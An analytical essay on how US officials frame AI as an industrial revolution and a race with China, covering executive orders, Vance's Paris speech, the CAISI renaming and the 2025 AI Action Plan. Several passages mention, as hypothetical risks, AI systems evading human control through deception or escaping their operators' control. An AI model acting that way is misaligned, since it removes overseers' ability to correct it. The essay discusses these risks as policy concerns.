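# How the US government describes AI as a new industrial revolution and a race, and what that does to AI safety policy

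## The two official descriptions of AI and where they came from

Since January 2025, senior US officials have described artificial intelligence (AI) both as an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and as a contest between countries, chiefly the United States and China, that the United States has to win. Officials often use both descriptions in the same speech, and they use both to justify lighter rules for AI companies, faster construction of data centres, and decisions about which countries may buy American chips. Both descriptions also affect the standing of AI safety, the work and rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse by people and loss of human control.

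Presidents of both parties have written about American leadership in AI since 2016, and about foreign competitors since at least 2019. They usually paired leadership with safety, and Joe Biden treated safety as part of leadership. In January 2025, Donald Trump continued to write about leadership but left out safety.

### How the two frames work

Both descriptions are frames, meaning that each selects what counts as the problem, what is at stake and which remedy makes sense. For example, after a river floods a town, a mayor who calls the flood an act of nature will treat it as a relief problem and ask for blankets and emergency money. A mayor who blames neglected levees will treat it as a maintenance problem, ask for engineers and perhaps want someone to resign. The two mayors can agree on every fact about the flood. A frame can therefore be accurate and still steer policy, because it determines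 which facts people treat as important before they debate what to do.

The industrial-revolution frame holds that if AI can raise output as steam and electricity did, a country that adopts it widely will grow far richer than it otherwise would. The main danger, on this view, is missing out because companies build elsewhere, later, or not at all. Because lost growth compounds, delay costs more than it appears to. Anything that slows people building or using AI therefore becomes a problem to fix, whether it is a permit for a power line or a rule that requires tests before release. Vice President JD Vance argued along these lines in Paris in February 2025.

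The weakest step in this argument is the last one, from "obstacles" to "rules". Someone could accept all the claimed gains and still think that accidents and public distrust hold AI back more than regulation does. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council in Barack Obama's White House, offers early evidence for that view. AI experts at the government's workshops had named concern about safety and control as one of the main factors limiting AI's use in the real world. If they were right, some safety rules would speed up adoption.

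In the race frame, China wants the same AI capabilities as the United States and is working hard to get them. Whichever country gets them first gains an advantage that the other cannot easily undo, whether in weapons and intelligence, in markets, or in the technical standards that everyone else must follow. Coming second is therefore worse than growing a little more slowly. Officials judge every policy by the time it takes, so a three-month safety test shortens the lead by three months. Trump used the frame in its plainest form in a November 2025 order on AI for scientific research, which states that "America is in a race for global technology dominance" in AI (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025).

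This argument holds only if the race has an end point or the leader can keep its lead. If a follower can copy the leader's work within months, being first matters much less. The race frame also favours some protective measures over others. Guarding a model against theft helps the leader stay ahead, so AI security (the narrower concern with cyberattack, weapons, espionage and stolen models) is easy to justify in a race. Testing whether a system can escape its operators' control is harder to justify, unless officials believe that such a failure could itself lose the race. Researchers have built formal models of how competitors trade safety for speed under these conditions.

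The two descriptions are easy to combine, since the economic transformation is something to race for and the rival is a reason to hurry. They are still separate claims. An economic transformation need not have one winner, and Americans did not grow poorer because Germans also electrified their factories. Countries can also race without an economic transformation at stake, as they did to the Moon. The difference matters when, for example, a Chinese company wants to buy American AI chips. An official who thinks mainly about industrial growth sees revenue and another customer for American technology, while one who thinks mainly about the race may see a rival acquiring the means to catch up.

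### What presidents and their advisers wrote, 2016–2024

Obama's officials published two reports on AI in the last months of his presidency. One, published in October 2016 by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, treated AI as a source of public benefit that needed research money and careful handling. The council's technology committee shared the view, then common among private-sector experts, that "General AI", a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks, was decades away. It concluded that worries about a future system far more intelligent than people "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those worries were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible and to fund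 research on the distant ones.

The council was stricter about systems ready for use. It wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners lack justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. Some of the people most worried about advanced AI were pleased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI more capable than people, called the outcome "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

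In its October report, the council recommended that the government monitor AI abroad for "early warning of important changes arising elsewhere" and engage more deeply with foreign governments. It listed Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and Italy, but not China, as countries with which American officials had already held talks on AI.

One passage by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) comes close to the later description of AI as a new industrial revolution. It quotes a speech by Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, in which he said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". The NSTC used the quotation to support more federal money for basic research and did not yet use this worry to argue for fewer rules.

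*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, published by the Executive Office of the President in December 2016, made the comparison with the nineteenth century. Obama's economists wrote that machines and lower-skilled labour had together replaced many skilled crafts. Output per hour rose and inequality fell, but some artisans found that the market no longer valued their skills. SiliconANGLE (2016), a technology news site, said the report drew a comparison with the plight of factory workers in the Industrial Revolution, but the report's own summary describes artisans as the ones who lost out.

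This history led the economists to worry that the gains from AI would be shared unevenly. They cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two, and expected lower-paid workers to bear most of the losses. Alongside investment in AI, they proposed better schooling, retraining, stronger unemployment insurance and wage insurance. They used "winner-take-most" to describe competition between companies, not countries, and mentioned "America's continued leadership" in AI in the last sentence of their summary. About eight years later, officials used the same historical analogy to argue against regulation instead.

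Trump made leadership in AI the main theme during his first term, when he signed Executive Order 13859 on 11 February 2019. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. In the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump called continued leadership "of paramount importance" to economic and national security and told agencies to protect American AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", without naming any country. Much of the 2025 programme already appears in the order, including an action plan to protect the American advantage and a memorandum telling agencies to consider ways of reducing barriers to AI. But Trump wanted to reduce barriers to "the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", and he listed public trust, civil liberties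 and privacy among the order's principles.

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission told Congress that the country was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era and that China could overtake it as the world's leader in AI within a decade. Half of the report is titled "Winning the Technology Competition". One chapter covers how to establish justified confidence in AI systems, so even this early and forceful description of AI as a race allowed for testing.

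Biden went further than any earlier president in putting safety first. He opened Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 30 October 2023), by describing AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The first of his eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure", which he said required ways to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use".

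The order's strongest provision required companies to report to the government if they were training, or planning to train, the most capable models. Biden imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report how they protected the training process, who held the finished model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23. Biden's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. Companies did not need the government's approval to release a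 model.

Biden also called for US leadership in the order, writing that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". He added that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", because it also required having safeguards and promoting them abroad. He wanted to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

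A year later, Biden wrote about the competitors with more urgency. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed on 24 October, he warned that if the government failed to act with "responsible speed", it risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" who were "working hard to catch up". He ordered agencies to recruit foreign talent, speed up permits for data centres and guard American AI from foreign spies. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2024) concluded that the administration took the threat of losing "the global AI race" seriously.

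But Biden presented testing as one way to stay ahead. He wrote that testing infrastructure would be essential "to preserving United States AI leadership", because the country had historically led in standards as well as in inventions. He made the AI Safety Institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested before release. The tests were to cover cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons and "system autonomy", among other risks. All of this was voluntary, so the memorandum is only limited evidence of a strict regime.

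### Executive Order 14179

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day through Executive Order 14148, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many accounts merge the two acts. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation with a database of national AI policies, credits Order 14179 with the revocation and dates it 20 January. Trump's own wording encouraged the confusion. In a December 2025 order (White House, 2025), he wrote that he had used Order 14179 to revoke "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

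In Order 14179, Trump told three of his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's revoked order, and to identify any that obstructed his new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The review also covered the national security memorandum, because Biden had issued it to fulfil a section of the revoked order. Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

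The new policy, stated in one sentence, is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In 2019 Trump had set the milder goal of sustaining and enhancing the country's "scientific, technological, and economic leadership position". He now also asked for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears in the new order only where it gives the title of Biden's order, and the word "risk" does not appear.

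The omission of words from a two-page order proves little by itself. Order 14179 did not abolish the AI Safety Institute or forbid testing, and Trump left his advisers to decide which safety measures counted as obstacles. But the order changed the standard for that decision. Under Biden, a safety measure could count as part of American leadership, whereas Trump's reviewers had to ask whether it stood in the way of dominance, and the order gave them no safety goal to weigh against that.

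Trump's treatment of another Biden order suggests the same thing. On 14 January 2025, in his last week in office, Biden signed an order on the infrastructure needed for American competitiveness in AI. Trump revoked the safety order within a day of taking office, but Counsel Stack records that he left the infrastructure order in force until 23 July 2025.

### The officials

The White House order assigned the review and the action plan to the president's science adviser, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. The first post soon went to Michael Kratsios and the second to David Sacks, a venture capitalist. Along with Trump and Vance, the officials below have done the most to describe AI to the public and to turn those descriptions into policy.

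| Official | Office | Took it up | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | President | January 2025 (first term 2017–2021) | Signs the executive orders |
| JD Vance | Vice president | January 2025 | Gave the administration's first major speech on AI abroad |
| David Sacks | Special advisor for AI and crypto | January 2025 | Co-wrote the action plan |
| Michael Kratsios | Director, Office of Science and Technology Policy | March 2025 | Co-wrote the action plan |
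| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy advisor on AI | January 2025 | Worked with Sacks |
| Howard Lutnick | Secretary of commerce | February 2025 | Oversees chip export controls and the federal testing body |
| Scott Bessent | Secretary of the treasury | January 2025 | Leads on economic and financial policy |
| Pete Hegseth | Secretary of defense, also styled secretary of war since September 2025 | January 2025 | Directs military use of AI |
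| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | 2026 | Trump's choice in October 2026 to head a task force on AI |

Sacks and Krishnan came to the subject from venture capital, where Vance had also worked before he entered the Senate. Kratsios had the longest record in government. He was already working on technology policy in the White House when Trump signed the 2019 order, which called for safe testing.

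## Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, Vance argued for the goal of AI dominance, which Trump had stated but did not argue for in a single sentence of Order 14179 nineteen days earlier. Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of political leaders, executives and civil society groups that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said near the start that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" and not "to talk about AI safety", the title of a summit held in Britain in 2023.

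Macron had already turned the meeting towards innovation and investment, as the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) notes, and Vance endorsed that emphasis. He then set out four priorities:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the preferred partner of countries and businesses adopting AI.
- The administration would avoid "excessive regulation", which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
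- American AI would stay free from ideological bias and would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".
- AI would follow a "pro-worker growth path" and create jobs in the United States.

Vance said AI would "never replace human beings" and would raise workers' wages. Obama's economists had looked at the same industrial history and expected some workers to lose badly. Vance promised workers a seat at the table in major federal decisions, and schools that would teach students to supervise AI tools, but he announced no programme for people whose jobs disappear. Sixteen months later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear what policy would follow. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

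### The argument, step by step

Vance made his economic case about halfway through. The world faced "a new industrial revolution", he said, and he compared it to the arrival of steam power and of Bessemer steel, the nineteenth-century process that made steel cheap. But it would "never come to pass" if overregulation kept innovators from taking the necessary risks. With one unstated assumption filled in (the fourth line), the argument runs as follows:

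1. AI could bring economic gains on the scale of an industrial revolution.
2. Those gains depend on innovators taking risks, and on countries building the power plants and chip factories that AI needs.
3. Regulation, including rules that people propose in the name of safety, discourages the risk-taking and the building.
4. The harm that such rules would prevent is smaller than the gains they would cost.
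5. Governments should therefore hold back on regulation and concentrate on opportunity.

Vance had good reason to say that AI "cannot take off" without new energy infrastructure. But even if the comparison with steam is sound, the rules that slow power plants are mostly different from those that would make companies test their models, so a government can relax the energy rules and keep the testing rules. Vance treated safety and building as rivals when he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. They may compete for a minister's attention, but they don't compete for the same engineers or permits.

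Vance cited two European Union laws as evidence that regulation deters innovation: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. He said that smaller firms face endless legal costs under the GDPR and that some block European users. This is plausible, since a fixed legal bill is a greater burden for a start-up than for Google. But neither law was written to address dangerous AI, and safety rules can exempt small firms. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main requirements that the best-known state safety bills, in California and New York, would place on the biggest companies: publish a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, check whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and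 tell the government if so. It is hard to see how these requirements would "snuff out the startups and the grad students", as Vance feared regulation might.

Vance also credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its investment, and expected the United States to receive over half of the roughly $700 billion in global AI spending in 2028. Yet Biden's requirement that companies report on their largest models had applied for about a year when Trump revoked it, and three weeks later Vance still called his country "the leader in AI". This suggests that a modest safety rule can coexist with American leadership, though the requirement was too light and short-lived to show that heavy rules are harmless.

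Vance did not say how to tell when regulation becomes excessive, which is where people disagree, or estimate the harm that rules might prevent. He came closest to discussing that harm in a story about holding the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse by bad people but leaves out a possibility that worries many safety researchers, which is that an AI system, unlike a sabre, could act in ways its own operators cannot control.

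### Four meanings of safety

Vance used "safety" for several things, and he objected to them for different reasons.

| Concern | What Vance said about it | His position |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and loss of control | Contrasted the earlier summit's title with "AI opportunity" | Concerns remain, but opportunity comes first |
| Harmful or false content online | Criticised Europe's rules on "so-called misinformation" | Protect children from predators; let adults read what they like |
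| Rules that large companies request | Asked whether they serve the public or the company | Suspicion |
| Theft and hostile use of AI | Promised to guard chips and AI from adversaries | Firm government action, though he did not call it safety |

Objections to one kind of AI safety policy do not automatically apply to another. Someone can oppose government policing of misinformation and still want AI labs to test whether their models help people make nerve agents. Vance's examples of AI gone wrong were image generators that drew a black George Washington and female soldiers of the First World War. These examples concern content and bias. They are little help in judging the risk of accidents, of which he gave no example.

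Vance added at the end that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", "but focus matters". A reasonable listener could accept that safety should come second and still ask what the administration would do about it. Vance made no proposals on safety, though he did say specifically that the administration would work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries" who sought dangerous AI capabilities.

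Vance's suspicion of incumbents has some basis, because established firms do sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. But it was at best half right about the AI industry in 2025. At the same summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, according to the Associated Press report *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Dario Amodei, who heads its competitor Anthropic, wanted the risks of AI to be central to the next summit. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the industry's biggest companies promoting the contest with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had used that contest to argue against safety regulation. Companies were pushing both for and against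 regulation, so Vance's question about who benefits applies equally to those asking for fewer rules.

### How supporters and critics read it

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech the same day in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle (roughly, that a new technology should wait until its makers show it is safe) in favour of "permissionless innovation", under which people may build first and governments step in if harm appears. It called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and said that opponents of innovation had used earlier summits to try to slow or pause AI development.

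R Street also argued that if European regulators weaken American technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and free speech and privacy will suffer along with growth. It cited the recent success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a warning. The race frame gives Europeans who don't care about American profits a reason to go easy on American firms, which the industrial comparison alone cannot do. The argument still needs evidence that European rules would cripple those firms, and a safety test they can pass in a few weeks would not obviously do so. R Street's account of Biden is also one-sided, since he had written of AI's promise as well as its peril.

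GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) describes the speech as placing innovation above regulation and international accords. European leaders at the summit disagreed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape but also said that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". AI experts at the Obama government's workshops had made much the same point, which counts against Vance's assumption that safety rules slow the industry down. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a NATO commander, said that without ways to control AI "we will lose control of everything".

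### The unsigned declaration

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories' pledges included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy", reducing digital divides, and protecting human rights, gender equality and intellectual property.

Tom Wells, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the challenge AI poses to national security. He said the decision not to sign was "not about the U.S." Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance had also refused to sign. Adamson and Madhani give no separate American reason, so the best guide is Vance's speech, in which he asked for international regulation that fosters AI "rather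 than strangles it". Judging by the two texts, the pledges on gender equality and inclusion also fitted badly with Trump's demand for AI free from "engineered social agendas".

The two governments therefore seem to have stayed out for nearly opposite reasons, Britain because the text did too little on security and the United States because it distrusted this kind of agreement. The refusal is weak evidence about the American commitment to safety, since "safe" was one of seven adjectives the text applied to AI and none of the reported pledges obliged anyone to test a model. The refusal may have done more damage to American diplomacy than to safety. Vance had just offered the United States as everyone's partner of choice, but it was China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who told the summit that his government wanted to help set global rules.

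### Could the United States pause?

In Paris, Vance warned of "authoritarian regimes" that steal AI and sell subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, but he did not name China. He named it in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for The New York Times' *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*. Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause.

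In Paris, Vance argued that restraint would reduce growth, a loss that a government could in principle weigh against the chance of a disaster. In the interview, his objection depended on what a rival would do, so no amount of evidence about the danger could settle the matter alone. But he did not dismiss the danger or say that a pause would be wrong if China stopped as well. His objection leaves room for a joint pause that each side could check. If neither government tries to find out whether the other would agree, however, the doubt about China has the same practical effect as a refusal.

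By September 2026, Vance sounded uneasy about AI for other reasons. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that, in a podcast interview, he was hesitant about the personification of AI and some of its uses. The article contrasts his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that the government's AI testing body would drop "safety" from its name, changing from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" introduced "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence,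 he said CAISI would ensure that AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language somewhat contradictory.

Lutnick's complaint was also an odd one to make about this institute, because its tests were voluntary and those Biden had listed for it concerned cyberattack, weapons and autonomous systems, not speech. He conflated censorship with regulation, much as Vance had in Paris.

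Much of the work survived. CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and remained the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. It would still evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department did change how it described those risks. It told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and its examples left out "system autonomy", which Biden's 2024 memorandum had included. The examples are not a complete list, so CAISI could still study loss of control. But an organization that looks first for risks it can already demonstrate is likely to be late in studying one that researchers mostly expect from future systems.

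The department also gave CAISI tasks that fit the view of AI as a race. The center was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in foreign models, and assess the state of international competition. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and help secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

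Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by an advocacy group, relays the view that the institute's core mission continued under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025), in a second opinion piece in July, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks supports the first view on testing, and Trump's officials later gave CAISI more testing to do. But Carvao has the better case about the institute's purpose. CAISI is now also responsible for opposing foreign restrictions that it considers unnecessary, yet if it found that an American model helped people to build weapons, it would give foreign governments a reason to restrict that model.

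## The AI Action Plan, July 2025

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the testing institute, Trump's advisers published the action plan required by Order 14179. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The 23-page plan, published under the title "Winning the Race", is the administration's fullest statement of AI as an industrial revolution and as a race. It also contains more safety policy than Vance's speech in Paris would have led readers to expect.

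### One race, three revolutions

The three officials begin by writing that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They say America must win this race as it won the space race.

In the second paragraph, the officials present an industrial revolution as a prize for winning the race. They predict that AI will bring it about by helping Americans discover materials, make drugs and harness energy. They also predict an information revolution, with new forms of education and media, and a renaissance, in which AI helps people read ancient scrolls and make breakthroughs in mathematics. They write that all three could happen at once, and that the opportunity is "ours to seize, or to lose".

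In Paris, Vance had warned that regulation could stop an industrial revolution. The plan presents that revolution as the result of winning a race. Little in its examples requires winning. A drug discovered in Shanghai can still cure people in Ohio, and people anywhere can read a deciphered scroll. Military advantage is different, because one country's gain can be another's loss. The officials present the two kinds of benefit together without arguing that they are connected, so gains that many countries could share appear to depend on winning.

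The space race is also an awkward precedent. It had a finishing line, which the United States crossed in July 1969, whereas a country can have the largest AI ecosystem one year and the second largest the next. The federal government ran and paid for the Moon programme, but under the plan private companies do most of the building while agencies help them or avoid hindering them. After a fire killed three astronauts in a launch rehearsal in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for about twenty months while engineers reworked the spacecraft. The United States still reached the Moon first, so the space race gives little support to the idea that delaying for safety means losing.

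### Trump's speech and the three orders

Trump presented the plan the same day at a Washington summit that Sacks had organised with his colleagues from the technology podcast All-In. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* reports that Trump called AI "one of the most important technological revolutions in the history of the world" and complained about the word "artificial". He acted on that complaint in September 2026. He also said that winning would test the country's capacities as nothing had "since the dawn of the space age". Kratsios told reporters that winning was "non-negotiable", according to Fox News.

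In Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, a transcript of the event, Trump says that AI has the potential "for peril as well as for progress". Biden opened his 2023 order with almost the same pairing and used it to introduce testing requirements. Trump concluded instead that the peril was another reason for America to pioneer the technology "first and best".

That reasoning suits some dangers better than others. Having powerful AI first offers some protection against what a hostile government might do with it. But the country that builds it first is also the first to face the risk that a system could escape its makers' control, and hurrying increases that risk.

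VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI* quotes Trump as saying that "the greatest threat of all is to forfeit the race". He was talking about exports and the risk of partners turning to rival technology, so it would be unfair to read this as his overall ranking of AI's dangers. He also said he wanted smart rules, and called for a single federal standard to replace state rules. But he told the audience that America was leading China "very substantially". If so, the country had more time for testing than the rest of the speech implied.

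After the speech he signed three executive orders:

- **Order 14318, on data centres.** Trump told agencies to support projects with loans, grants and tax incentives and to speed up their permits, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* explains. The text in the Federal Register (2025) defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI.
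- **Order 14319, on "woke AI".** Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) notes that the White House budget office had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies a further 90 to adopt procedures. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, according to ETO's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).
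- **Order 14320, on exports.** Trump set up a programme to sell the American "AI stack" abroad, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that a country needs in order to use AI.

None of these orders deals with weapons, accidents or loss of control. Executive orders instruct agencies, while the plan consists of "recommended policy actions", so Trump used his formal powers that day for construction, exports and ideological neutrality, and left the safety measures as recommendations. His summary of the plan had a similar emphasis. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, but Trump listed them as infrastructure, exports and getting rid of "woke" AI.

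### From the race to an agency's instructions

The White House counted more than 90 federal policy actions in the plan, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. Others count over 100 because many items contain several tasks or name several agencies. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) reports that officials expected to carry out the actions within six to twelve months.

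Under its innovation pillar, the AI Action Plan recommends cutting federal rules, considering a state's AI laws when awarding money, and spreading AI through science, industry, government and the armed forces. The infrastructure pillar covers power, chip factories, data centres and the electricians and technicians to build them. Under the diplomacy and security pillar, agencies would promote American AI abroad, keep advanced chips from adversaries, counter Chinese influence in international bodies and study the national-security risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time.

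The recommendations on permits show how the race becomes an instruction:

1. The United States has barely expanded its energy capacity since the 1970s, and China has meanwhile enlarged its grid fast.
2. AI dominance depends on reversing this trend.
3. Environmental permits make it almost impossible to build at the necessary speed.
4. Agencies should therefore exempt data-centre work that normally has no significant environmental effect from full review, and put all eligible projects through FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits.

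Executive Order 14318 directed federal agencies to carry out much of this. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, reports that the expansion of a QTS site in Richmond became the first data-centre project in the FAST-41 federal permitting process. The claim that the US is in a race with China is most persuasive on energy, because power stations take years to build and anyone can compare the two countries' output. Building more of this infrastructure also does very little harm to AI safety, as with the power plants that Vance wanted.

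The plan also uses the race to justify its main recommendation on testing. It says that because America leads, the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. It therefore recommends that CAISI evaluate the models so that the government understands those risks early. This is a good argument for testing, and it could persuade officials who don't care about AI safety for its own sake. But it fits poorly with the introduction, because if adversaries will have similar capabilities "in the near future", America's lead is short and winning is worth less than the talk of dominance suggests.

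### The safety provisions

The AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict and the military cannot easily rely on it where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and robustness (making it resist inputs designed to cause failure).

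The stated reason for the programme is its military usefulness, but someone worried about losing control of AI would want to fund much the same work, because the results would help anyone who needs to understand a model. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the programme "great to see" and hoped it would extend to neglected subjects such as how several AI systems interact.

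The AI Action Plan kept the testing role that Lutnick had given CAISI in June, for both American and foreign models, and listed radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among the risks to test for. CAISI would work "in partnership with" developers, so the testing would remain voluntary. Several agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date. The plan does not specify what should happen if an American model does badly, and it contains no threshold at which a company would have to delay a release.

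The strictest safety rule in the plan applies to biology laboratories. Companies make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could use AI to design a pathogen and then buy the DNA to build it. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the sequences ordered and verify customers' identities. The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", in which suppliers declare that they comply. Suppliers would also share data about suspicious customers.

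That last measure addresses a gap that lets someone split an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes a customer-screening database to close the gap, but warns that Congress would probably have to fund it.

The AI Action Plan recommends adding AI incidents to the government's existing emergency procedures. NIST, the measurement agency that houses CAISI, would work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams, and the federal cybersecurity agency would revise its playbooks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead a new centre, the AI-ISAC, to share threat information among operators of critical infrastructure. These measures would help a hospital or a power company whose AI fails, but they would do less to inform the government of a failure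 inside an AI laboratory, because agencies would only "encourage" people to share information about vulnerabilities.

The AI Action Plan recommends that NIST delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The deletions would not affect guidance on weapons or loss of control, but they would narrow the government's account of what can go wrong. This is consistent with Vance's position in Paris, where he treated rules on misinformation as a form of censorship.

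### Which risks the race frame lets in

Most of the dangers the plan discusses in detail are ones a rival could exploit: weapons, cyberattacks, stolen technology, poisoned training data, and hidden access in foreign software. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, predicted that new national-security rules would address several safety issues. Describing AI as a race is useful for risks that rivals could exploit, because it gives officials who distrust regulation a reason to fund testing.

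The race framing works less well for dangers that don't involve an enemy. Like Lutnick's statement in June, the plan's passage on testing leaves out the "system autonomy" that Biden had included. It lists cyberattacks, weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities". CAISI could study autonomous behaviour under the last of these, and the introduction promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". Still, the plan mentions loss of control only indirectly, as a lack of predictability that makes AI harder to use. The plan also recommends nothing to stop competing companies from releasing models too early, a danger that a race would tend to increase.

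The plan takes false information more seriously when a rival is involved. CAISI would test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, while NIST would remove references to misinformation from its guide. An official could defend the difference by saying that foreign propaganda is a security problem, whereas judging what Americans say threatens free speech. But that defense does not address the harm to a user whom an American chatbot misleads about a medicine.

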